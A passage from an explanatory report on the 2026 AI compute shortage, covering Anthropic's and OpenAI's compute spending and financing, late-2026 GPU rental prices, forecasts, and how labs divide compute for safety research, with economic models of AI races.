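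Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute spending fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. The company attributed the fall mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute, about half of the quarter's $9.9 billion compute bill. At the second-quarter ratio, the same revenue would have needed about $8.2 billion of compute, or $1.7 billion less. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million, and adding that back to revenue reduces the difference to about $1.4 billion. This is a rough upper limit on what buying late cost Anthropic in the quarter, because the bill also includes research that doesn't bring in revenue immediately.

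The price cuts are surprising, since a seller that cannot meet demand normally charges more. But OpenAI was also cutting its prices for developers, and customers could switch between the two companies. The labs therefore rationed mostly by limiting quantity rather than raising prices, as TSMC did with its wafers. They did charge heavy users more by selling subscriptions with higher limits, some for over $200 a month.

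OpenAI also ran short of compute and shut down Sora, its video generator, to free capacity for other work, according to Albergotti (2026) in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that by September both labs were looking for small data centres of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were late. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so one such site would have added between 1% and 2%.

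### Research came before customers

Anthropic also had to divide its compute between research and customers. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Less than $3 billion of compute therefore supported $16.3 billion of revenue, and the company was limiting its customers' use while research took most of its compute.

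Epoch AI estimates that about 40% of Anthropic's 2025 spending on training, research and serving went to serving customers. The share therefore seems to have fallen during the shortage, although the 2025 figures come from press reports and may count some costs differently. Anthropic did ask one concession of its researchers by scheduling training runs to avoid peak hours, when customers needed the chips most.

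Protecting research makes sense if customers choose mainly by the quality of the model. A customer who hits a limit may return next month, but a lab with a worse model can lose customers for as long as it takes to train a better one. Anthropic's third quarter fits this view. Its revenue grew by 47%, compared with 144% in the second quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown largely to a period in which Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its competitors'. Several of Anthropic's releases were unpopular, while OpenAI's Astra impressed users. Anthropic had much more compute in the third quarter than in the spring, when it was growing fastest.

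### Why newer labs could not buy in

Epoch AI reports that GPU rents rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 and considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. A rise of that size would take the price of a one-year H100 contract from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to about $2.20.

A start-up with good investors could have paid 30% more, but contract length was a greater obstacle. Most new capacity went into contracts of about five years, and rentals for less than three years nearly stopped.

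Chip owners had a good reason to insist on long contracts. Suppose that one buys and installs an accelerator for $50,000, and can either rent it out for five years at $14,000 a year, or for one year at $20,000 and then at whatever the market pays. After the first year, market rents might hold at $14,000 or collapse to $5,000. Ignoring interest and electricity, the owner's profit over five years is:

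| | Rents hold | Rents collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year contract | +$20,000 | +$20,000 |
| One-year rental, then market rents | +$26,000 | −$10,000 |

An owner using its own money might take the risk, but most owners borrow. A lender gains nothing from the extra $6,000 and may not be repaid if rents collapse, so lenders want a five-year contract with a tenant who will still be paying in the fifth year.

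Even Anthropic had trouble financing its compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created to buy Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt, and the lenders can seize the machines if it stops paying. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, promised to cover most of any loss on $30 billion of the debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee, ranks behind the rest for repayment, and pays 8.5%.

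Financing the data centres also required a guarantor. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres that Anthropic will use, and will rent them to Fluidstack, which operates data centres for others. Google agreed to step in if Fluidstack stops paying. At the one site whose terms Epoch AI describes, Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years.

Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced this building programme, and it needed suppliers to guarantee most of the debt. A new lab with no revenue has less to offer lenders, and suppliers have less reason to guarantee its payments because it will buy fewer chips. Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its chip rent. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so any amount borrowed grows by about half in five years.

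The Information, reporting on a panel of neocloud executives, argues that capital, not compute, has become the main bottleneck in building AI infrastructure. Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the largest labs. Both can be right, because lenders were willing to finance a few tenants on a huge scale. Jensen Huang has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and only a handful of labs can borrow that much.

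It was easier for a new company to enter the market as a supplier of compute than as a lab, because a supplier can borrow against a well-known customer's commitment to pay, while a lab has to make that commitment itself. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic signed a $10 billion agreement with Volta Infra, a company only seven months old, according to *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026).

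Academic researchers could afford even less compute. According to CNAS, Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American scientists access to compute, while the largest cloud companies' capital spending in the same year was roughly $690 billion, about 23,000 times as much.

Some younger companies avoided the problem by not training a model from scratch. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight one, as many start-ups had done in 2024. The evidence that other start-ups were shut out comes from contract terms, not from a count of those that tried and failed to get compute. Some may have given up for other reasons, such as the difficulty of competing with OpenAI.

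### Whether scarcity protects the leaders

A shortage arguably entrenches the leading labs. A lab with high revenue can sign long contracts for compute, use it to build better models, and earn still more, while latecomers fall further behind.

The largest labs widened their lead over the rest of the market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total stock of compute roughly tripled, and expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to grow about fourfold in 2026. The two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

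The argument is much worse at explaining the order among the leaders. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 70% of OpenAI's data-centre power, by OpenAI's estimate, and it had spent just over 40% as much on cloud compute that year. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion, against a little over $40 billion for OpenAI. Google DeepMind may have had more compute than either, but Epoch AI judged it to be behind both in coding agents in May. xAI had enough chips to train frontier models but chose to rent many of them to a competitor.

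Anthropic's lead in revenue came from products that developers wanted, above all Claude Code. That success let it sign contracts for chips it had been too cautious to order a year earlier. So the shortage seems to have protected the richest labs as a group without preventing changes in their ranking. OpenAI's advantage in compute may have helped it produce the models that slowed Anthropic's growth in the third quarter, but too little is known about how those models were trained to be sure.

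### Whether poorer labs caught up through efficiency

The opposite claim is that scarcity helps the labs with the least compute. Albergotti argues that constraints are often good for innovation and that a shortage of compute, like a shortage of money, forces companies to concentrate on their best ideas. By this argument, poorer labs would have the strongest reason to find methods that use less compute, and those methods would close the gap with the leaders. But Albergotti's main example is the closure of Sora, a side project at one of the richest labs.

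Open-weight models give a better test because many of the best ones come from developers with much less compute than OpenAI. If scarcity had pushed these developers to catch up, the gap between open-weight and closed models should have shrunk during the shortage. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, slightly more than in Epoch AI's previous measurement in October 2025.

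Four months is still a small gap. If a lab has a tenth of its rival's compute, and the rival's compute quadruples every year, the lab has as much as its rival had about 20 months earlier, since 4 raised to the power 1.66 is about 10. If capability depended on compute alone, the lab would be 20 months behind. A four-month lag would mean that better methods, published research and training on the output of stronger models make up for most of the difference. But those advantages existed before the shortage, and there is no sign that they grew during it.

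The leaders also became more efficient. Anthropic's compute spending per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Much of that fall came from spreading research costs over many more customers, but any method that cuts the cost of an answer is worth more to a lab that sells more answers. A poorer lab gains a lasting advantage from a new method only if it can keep the method secret, and developers of open-weight models publish much of their work.

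The slight widening since October 2025 is also weak evidence for entrenchment. It is small enough that the timing of particular model releases could explain it, and many of the developers involved are Chinese, so both the shortage and American export rules limited their compute.

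## The fall in chip rents in late 2026

Rents for Nvidia's newest chips rose steeply over the summer and early autumn of 2026, then began to fall in mid-October. By December, labs that the shortage had shut out could book thousands of chips without signing a five-year contract. It was much less certain whether a glut had begun.

### Which rents fell

SpaceX cut rents first, lowering its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in late November from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12, a fall of 20% to 35%. Small tenants now pay about the same hourly rate per chip as Anthropic and Google, which rent far more chips. This account comes from a SemiAnalysis report for paying clients, as summarised in 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026).

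According to the same report, Anthropic declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 of the older H200s. SpaceX is offering them from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate of $6.53. Neither company has confirmed the price cut or the lost lease, and Anthropic's reasons are unknown. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the fixed terms of some of its SpaceX contracts end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Parekh cites SemiAnalysis's explanation that SpaceX cut prices before other landlords because most of its leases are short and many new chips arrive in 2027.

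Several price series also show a fall, though not on the same scale. Ornn, which tracks completed rental deals, covers the H200 and two Blackwell chips, the B200 and the later B300. SemiAnalysis polls neoclouds and their customers about contracts of every length. It found in November that contract prices for the B300 and the GB300, which pairs the same GPU with an Nvidia-designed central processor, had fallen by 10% in a month. This was the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗* (2026).

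Other figures show some rents rising. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that rents for the two Blackwell chips moved in opposite directions in a single week. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites figures from the data firm Silicon Data showing that B200 spot rents rose 28% between May and November.

| Measure | Chip | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
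| Completed deals (Ornn) | B300 | Mid-October peak to 24 November | −24% |
| Completed deals (Ornn) | H200 | Early-November peak to 24 November | −16% |
| Completed deals (Ornn) | B200 | Early-November peak to 24 November | −9% |
| Contract prices (SemiAnalysis) | B300, GB300 | October to November | −10% |
| Implied rental price (EconoTimes) | B300 | Week to 28 November | −5.7% |
| Implied rental price (EconoTimes) | B200 | Week to 28 November | +4.7% |
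| Short-term rents (Silicon Data) | B200 | May to November | +28% |

Rents were very high when the fall began. Parekh puts B200 rents in late November 48% above those of late August. If that figure and Ornn's 9% fall describe the same series, rents rose about 62% from late August to their peak and had lost less than a quarter of that gain by late November.

Even the discounted H200s are expensive to rent by past standards. At $5 an hour, a chip in constant use brings in about $43,800 a year, so its owner would recover the cost of buying and installing it in a little over a year. By Cheah's figures, the owner of an H100 recovered those costs in about the same time at $4.70 an hour, a price from before the worst of the 2024 fall.

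### Where the new supply comes from

For most of 2026, rentals of under three years were so rare that their prices were distorted. According to SemiAnalysis, three sources of new supply have revived this short-term market.

Nvidia's AICP programme with smaller clouds, including Firmus, Zankore, SharonAI and GMI, is bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity into use, mostly on contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity for short-term rent before it has tenants. About 300 megawatts more needs new tenants because an American rule stops Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad.

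If each GPU needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, Nvidia's programme would hold about 300,000 GPUs, and the capacity that Chinese tenants lost would hold about 150,000. SpaceX plans to build 3 gigawatts, which would hold 1.5 million, but it will keep some of the chips for its own AI models.

Most of this capacity will not be running until 2027, but it lowered contract prices in November. Buyers can now reserve 20,000 GB300s for February, so a lab has little reason to sign a two-year lease in November at a shortage price. Blackwell's expected arrival had a similar effect on H100 leases in 2024.

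Unlike new construction, the rule on Chinese tenants adds no chips to the world's stock. It only moves them from one group of labs to another, so any fall in American rents it causes comes with a shortage for the Chinese labs that lost access.

### Why one average price misleads

Elon Musk disputes that rents fell across the board. On 28 November he wrote that clusters of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, but that some tightly connected clusters were becoming much more expensive and SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). He repeated the point a week later in reply to SemiAnalysis's 10% figure.

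Both can be right. Suppose a landlord has 20 small tenants with 1,000 GPUs each and four large ones with 50,000 each, and changes its hourly rents as follows:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for small clusters | $15.00 | $11.00 | −27% |
| Rent for large clusters | $10.00 | $11.50 | +15% |
| Average per contract | $14.17 | $11.08 | −22% |
| Average per GPU | $10.45 | $11.45 | +10% |

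Rents would fall steeply in an index that weights every contract equally but rise in one that weights every GPU equally. Large, well-networked clusters matter most to labs that train frontier models, because a training run splits one computation across thousands of GPUs that must constantly exchange results. But a company that serves a finished model to customers can spread the work over many small clusters.

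Contract length distorts an average too. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, collected what a megawatt of AI capacity earns in a year under different commitments:

| Tenant's commitment | Example | Revenue per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | CoreWeave's short contracts | about $40 million |
| Initial term, then 90 days' notice | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google (HSBC estimate) | $22–50 million |
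| Three years | IREN's recent contracts | over $20 million |
| Five years | Nscale's average | $13.5 million |
| Five years | IREN with Microsoft | $9.7 million |

A megawatt on a short contract earns about four times as much as one that IREN, a neocloud, rents to Microsoft. Some of the gap is probably because the contracts were signed at different times, since rents rose during 2026. But if owners moved chips from short contracts to long ones, the average rent would fall even with no change in individual prices.

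Musk is so far the only named source for rising rents on large clusters, and he could benefit from the claim because SpaceX sells compute and its shares trade publicly. His company's offer of 50,000 H200s at a discount shows that size alone does not keep prices up.

Musk's own search for chips is better evidence of scarcity. In early December he asked cloud companies to rent him GB300s to run Grok, SpaceX's chatbot, so that the unrented part of its Colossus 2 data centre could be used only for training. IT之家's *马斯克在线急租现成的英伟达GB300算力，专供Grok推理* (2026) reports that he wanted only machines that were already running. This suggests that chips available immediately were still scarce in December, while chips for February were becoming easier to get. SpaceX was also trying to rent the kind of capacity that Musk says is getting cheaper, to free up the kind that he says is getting more expensive.

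### How to recognise a glut

A falling price alone cannot show whether there is a glut. Rents fall both when new supply arrives while demand holds and when demand drops, but customers rent more chips in the first case and fewer in the second. SemiAnalysis reads November as the first case because the number of deals rose and prices settled at a level where buyers and sellers could agree, which economists call a market-clearing price.

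Phantom orders make the early stages of a fall in rents hard to interpret. If a start-up asks five neoclouds for the same GPUs and signs with one, the other four could mistake its withdrawn requests for a fall in demand.

Inventory economics suggests looking at stocks and orders as well as prices:

| Sign | In a glut | In a market that has started to clear | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
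| Rents | Fall for every size and term | Fall mainly where new supply arrives | Falling for small clusters and many contracts, reportedly rising for large clusters |
| Number of deals | Falls | Rises | Rising, according to SemiAnalysis |
| Idle chips | Pile up even at lower rents | Find tenants soon | Reports of unsold servers, quantity unknown |
| Cancelled orders | Spread from buyers to factories | Stay rare or find other buyers | Some cuts to memory orders, which other buyers took up; unclear for accelerators |
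| Write-downs | Owners admit that their chips are worth less | Stay small | Too early, since accounts for the quarter come out in 2027 |

The clearest sign of a possible glut is the stock of unsold servers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" that appeared within weeks. Some unsold servers are normal when a market moves from five-year contracts to shorter ones, because providers have to find new customers more often. The unsold stock would be more worrying if it kept growing after rents had fallen.

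Anthropic's H200s do not yet count as idle chips, because SpaceX is offering them for 2027 and may find a tenant before then. Full chip factories are poor evidence against a glut, because they are working on orders that customers placed months earlier. In 2022 they stayed busy until after buyers had begun to cut back. According to EconoTimes, Altman has said that chipmakers projected more chips than OpenAI expected to use. If they built to those projections, the surplus would appear only after the chips had shipped.

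The evidence for early December is therefore more consistent with a market that has started to clear than with a glut, but it is thin. The news of SpaceX's cut, the 10% fall and the claim that deals are increasing all come from SemiAnalysis. Only the Ornn figures and The Information's reporting on servers independently check the weakness in prices.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to a briefing by The Information that Parekh quotes. Growth in shipments would slow from 61% in 2026 to 43% in 2027, and a glut would require demand to grow even more slowly than shipments.

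Chips also need data centres to run in. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, forecast in October that companies would complete more than 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, and suggested that the shortage could then move from buildings back to chips. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter had called SemiAnalysis's earlier forecast of 43 gigawatts too aggressive and expected about 25, which he described as a "hunch". But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count over 24 gigawatts at just 40 sites in an advanced stage of construction, most of them more than half finished. If those sites open on time, the hundreds of others would have to add almost nothing for Gerstner's figure to be right.

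Less than a month later, SemiAnalysis sharply lowered its own forecast of what buyers will spend on accelerators. The cut came 11 days after the previous version, according to 456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*. The figures below also draw on 钛媒体's *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元，降幅高达28%*, and the earlier forecasts for 2027 and 2029 follow from the size of the cuts:

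| Year | Earlier forecast | Forecast of 13 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about $775 billion | $627 billion | −19% |
| 2028 | $1.04 trillion | $758 billion | −28% |
| 2029 | about $1.35 trillion | $796 billion | −41% |
| 2030 | $1.53 trillion | $923 billion | −40% |

Spending still rises every year in the new forecast, but the four-year total is about a third lower than in the previous one. SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of the silicon in accelerators from 2026 to 2030 by only 17% (钛媒体's *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测*), so lower prices account for roughly half of the cut or more. Most of the cut is to Nvidia's revenue. SemiAnalysis reduced its forecast of the company's data-centre chip revenue by 22% for the first year and 66% for the fourth.

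SemiAnalysis gave three reasons: slower growth in the labs' revenue, tighter financing, and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres (EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026)). The first two reduce demand for chips. The delays can leave servers unsold even if demand hasn't fallen, because a company whose building is late has nowhere to put the chips it ordered.

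### What a real glut would do

Neoclouds with large debts would lose most. Take an invented neocloud that builds a 100-megawatt site for $5 billion and borrows $4 billion of it at 10% interest, to repay in five equal annual payments of about $1.06 billion. The table uses Cape Fear Advisors' revenue figures and supposes that short-term rents fall by three quarters:

| Neocloud's contracts | Annual revenue before the glut | Annual revenue in the glut | Annual debt payment |
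|---|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | $4.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.06 billion |
| Five years | $1.35 billion | $1.35 billion | $1.06 billion |

In the glut, the neocloud with short contracts earns too little rent to cover its debt payments, even before it buys electricity. The neocloud with five-year contracts can cover them as long as its tenants keep paying. But when a site opens matters as much as the contract, because a single year at the old rents would have brought the first neocloud almost as much as it borrowed. A neocloud that borrowed in 2026 and will start renting out chips in 2027 is in the worst position. Investors seem to have noticed, as shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius each fell by 11% on 24 November, the day of the SemiAnalysis report.

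If a neocloud went bankrupt, its chips would stay on the market. Its lenders would take them and rent them out or sell them for whatever they could get, which would push rents down further. The new owners would have paid less for the chips, so they could profit at rents that would bankrupt the old owners. Companies with plenty of cash, such as the largest clouds, would be well placed to buy.

A glut would make the fixed compute commitments that helped labs in 2026 expensive. If one lab has committed to 100,000 GPUs at $8 an hour each and a rival waits until the rent is $4, the first lab pays about $3.5 billion a year more for the same compute. Anthropic, with its fixed commitments to three clouds, would be in the first lab's position. It would also have had the chips throughout the shortage, which may be worth the extra cost if they helped it build better models.

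Newer labs would gain more from shorter contracts than from lower rents. Renting 20,000 GPUs at $10 an hour each costs $1.75 billion a year. A 10% fall in rent saves $175 million a year, but signing for one year instead of five cuts the lab's commitment from $8.8 billion to $1.75 billion. Few new labs can raise even the smaller sum. After rents fell in 2024, cheap chips mainly helped companies that adapted existing models, and a glut that did not extend to large clusters would probably do the same.

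The effects on chip factories would last longest. Customers order chips both to replace old ones and to expand, so orders depend on how fast their use of compute is growing. Suppose they replace a fifth of their chips each year:

| Year | Chips in use at the start | Growth in use | Orders to expand | Orders to replace | Total orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60% | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 160 | 10% | 16 | 32 | 48 |
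| 3 | 176 | 60% | 106 | 35 | 141 |

In the second year, customers use more compute than ever, but their orders fall by 40%. When growth returns in the third year, orders almost triple. Economists call this the accelerator effect, a term unrelated to AI accelerators. The bullwhip effect would widen these swings, because buyers with unsold chips would also run down their stocks before ordering more.

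A factory that planned to make 48 chips cannot make 141 a year later, so if a glut in 2027 led manufacturers to cut investment, it could cause another shortage, as the surplus of 2022 did. The risk is especially high in memory, where SemiAnalysis has already lowered its forecast of HBM demand by 30%. Long contracts with prepayments would make such cuts less likely. Without them, memory makers might halt new factories in 2027, which could leave AI labs short of memory around 2030 or later.

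## Safety spending when compute is scarce or cheap

Labs use the same chips to train models, serve customers and do safety research. In July 2023, while H100s were scarce, OpenAI set up a team for "superalignment", the problem of keeping humans in control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. It pledged the team a fixed amount of compute over four years, equal to 20% of what the company had secured by then.

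The team lasted ten months, until its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. The H100 shortage only partly explains this, because H100s were much easier to get by early 2024.

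Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the team's share of its compute would have shrunk as the total grew, because the pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had "to date" in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units that month, set aside 20 and then tripled its total every year, those 20 units would have made up 6.7% of the total after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three.

### How little compute safety gets

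In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that labs publish how they divide their compute, and gave a snapshot of its own division in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research done by AI took about 12%.

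Safety's share of Anthropic's total compute is smaller than its share of research and development compute, because the total also includes compute used by customers. The economist Li Gan estimates from Anthropic's prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of its compute spending (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). If research and development took 70%, safety got about 4% of the total. On Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill of $9.9 billion, that would be roughly $400 million.

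Yoshua Bengio and other prominent AI researchers argued in *Science* in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic would have to raise safety's share of its compute more than fivefold, from 6%, to reach a third.

The 6% figure covers one week and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. Safety work is hard to separate from other research, because making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check its figures.

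### Who gives way when supply falls

Take an invented lab with 100 units of compute. It uses 60 to serve customers, 35 for capability research, which makes models more powerful, and 5 for safety research. Its supply then falls by 20 units, and what safety loses depends on which uses the lab protects:

| What the lab protects | Customers | Capability research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 60 | 35 | 5 |
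| Nothing, so every use loses a fifth | 48 | 28 | 4 |
| Customers | 60 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Customers and safety | 60 | 15 | 5 |
| All research | 40 | 35 | 5 |

If a lab gives research only the compute left over after serving customers, modest changes in supply cause large changes in safety research. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for customers, 5 for safety research and 35 for everything else. If supply falls by 20% and the lab keeps 60 units for customers, cutting the rest in proportion halves safety research to 2.5 units. If supply instead rises by 20% and the lab divides the extra compute in the same proportion, safety research gets 7.5 units.

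In 2026, Anthropic did something closer to the last row when it limited its customers' use while most of its compute went to research. If safety was part of the protected budget, it may have lost little compute in the shortage. Protecting safety as well as customers would take little from the invented lab's capability research, which would drop to 15 units instead of 17.5.

A compute shortage can increase danger by slowing safety research and reduce it by slowing capability research. Economists have built several models of AI races that bear on which effect is larger.

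### A leader with room to be careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) contains the best-known model. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e, the "enmity" between teams, measures how much they mind losing.

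Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower gets s(1 − e) by letting it win. To win instead, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then what it can expect to get. It leaves the leader alone as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), so the leader can afford a safety level of

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

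With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the lead shrinks to 0.15, the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

In this model, a shortage that takes equal capability from both teams changes nothing, because only the lead matters. A shortage that mostly hurts the follower makes the leader more careful. Cheap chips that help the follower catch up make the race more dangerous. The compute gap between the largest labs and the rest widened during the 2026 shortage, which would be good for safety by this reasoning. But the leading labs stayed close to each other and changed places, so none had a large enough lead to be cautious without much risk of being overtaken.

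### What dearer compute does

Armstrong and colleagues' teams do not buy anything, so the price of chips plays no part. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add a price. Each lab buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s), with these results:

performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A and B are constants. The exponents β and α measure how quickly performance and safety improve with compute. The exponent θ measures the "safety tax", or how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. A lab's chance of winning the race is its share of all labs' combined performance. The variable s is the odds that a lab avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% probability. A disaster destroys the winner's prize, which is worth 1, and reduces every lab's payoff by a further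 d.

When the labs are identical, dearer compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

θ > α/β.

The condition holds because doubling both X_p and X_s changes a lab's safety odds by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. At θ = 1.5, doubling compute lowers odds of 4 to about 3.4, so the probability of avoiding a disaster falls from 80% to 77%. At θ = 0.5, the probability rises to 83%. More expensive compute has the opposite effect because labs buy less of it.

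The condition is about safe outcomes, and spending on safety can move the other way. A lab buys safety compute until the last dollar spent on it adds only a dollar to its expected payoff. For two identical labs, each with its own independent risk of causing a disaster, the model's equations then give

spending on safety = α × (½ + d) × P² × (1 − P),

where P is the probability that one lab avoids causing a disaster. Spending is highest at P = 2/3. A lab with a lower P gets too little from safety to spend much, since its rival or its own model will probably cause a disaster anyway. A lab with a higher P has little risk left to remove. A small rise in the price of compute therefore has four possible effects:

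| | P below 2/3 | P above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| θ above α/β | Safer, with more spending on safety | Safer, with less spending on safety |
| θ below α/β | Less safe, with less spending on safety | Less safe, with more spending on safety |

If P rises from 0.80 to 0.85, for example, safety spending falls by about 15%. So a drop in safety spending during a shortage would not prove that the shortage had made AI more dangerous.

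Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, which suggests a low θ. But the experiment measured how chatbots behave in conversation, and catastrophic risks may not follow the same pattern. The condition rests on numerical solutions for many combinations of values, not on a general proof.

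Shortages also raise prices unevenly. Google designs its own chips, for example, while Anthropic paid extra for compute it bought late. Jensen and colleagues find that if one lab gets compute cheaply enough, the chance of disaster becomes arbitrarily small, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can focus on safety. A small discount can do harm, because it improves the favoured lab's performance while leaving it under competitive pressure. The result for large discounts assumes that labs care only about winning. A lab that valued more powerful AI for its own sake would spend some of its discount on performance.

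### A shortage that slows everyone

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for labs to develop new capabilities more slowly so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon voiced support. A chip shortage slows labs even without an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would choose to slow down.

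Each firm picks a speed of development between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which stands for the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g that is less than 1. When the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. In the simplest version, this hazard is a constant rate, λ. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. (These are not the α and β of Jensen and colleagues.)

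If the hazard λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain a slower pace. If λ is above (1 − g)α, a race cannot last, and pacing is an equilibrium. Between the two values, either can happen. The lower cut-off comes from comparing both firms racing with both slowing down. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of their profits, so they will accept a hazard smaller than that. The upper cut-off applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever it does. Slowing down lowers that firm's growth by (1 − g)α, so it slows down only if the hazard is larger than that.

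The model contains no chips, but a shortage would lower the firms' top speed. If the top speed is v instead of 1, the cut-offs become (v − g)(α − β) and (v − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.45:

| | Top speed v | Safety speed g | Lower cut-off | Upper cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of chips | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Race |
| Shortage that slows only capability | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Race or pacing |
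| Worse shortage that slows only capability | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |
| Shortage that slows both | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Race |

A shortage can end the race if it slows capability development but not safety research. If it slows both equally, the firms race as before. In the second row, pacing is possible but not certain, because each firm may still race if it expects the other to.

### A race with numbers attached

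In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises by itself, so firms spend nothing on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs whose compute doubles every six months. Each lab divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

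Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later capability level less dangerous, so a slower lab reaches each level better prepared. It also spends longer at each level, which adds some danger. Labs still have reason to hurry, because arriving earlier improves their chance of winning a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Labs also hurry because each counts only its share of the danger its speed creates for everyone.

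A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

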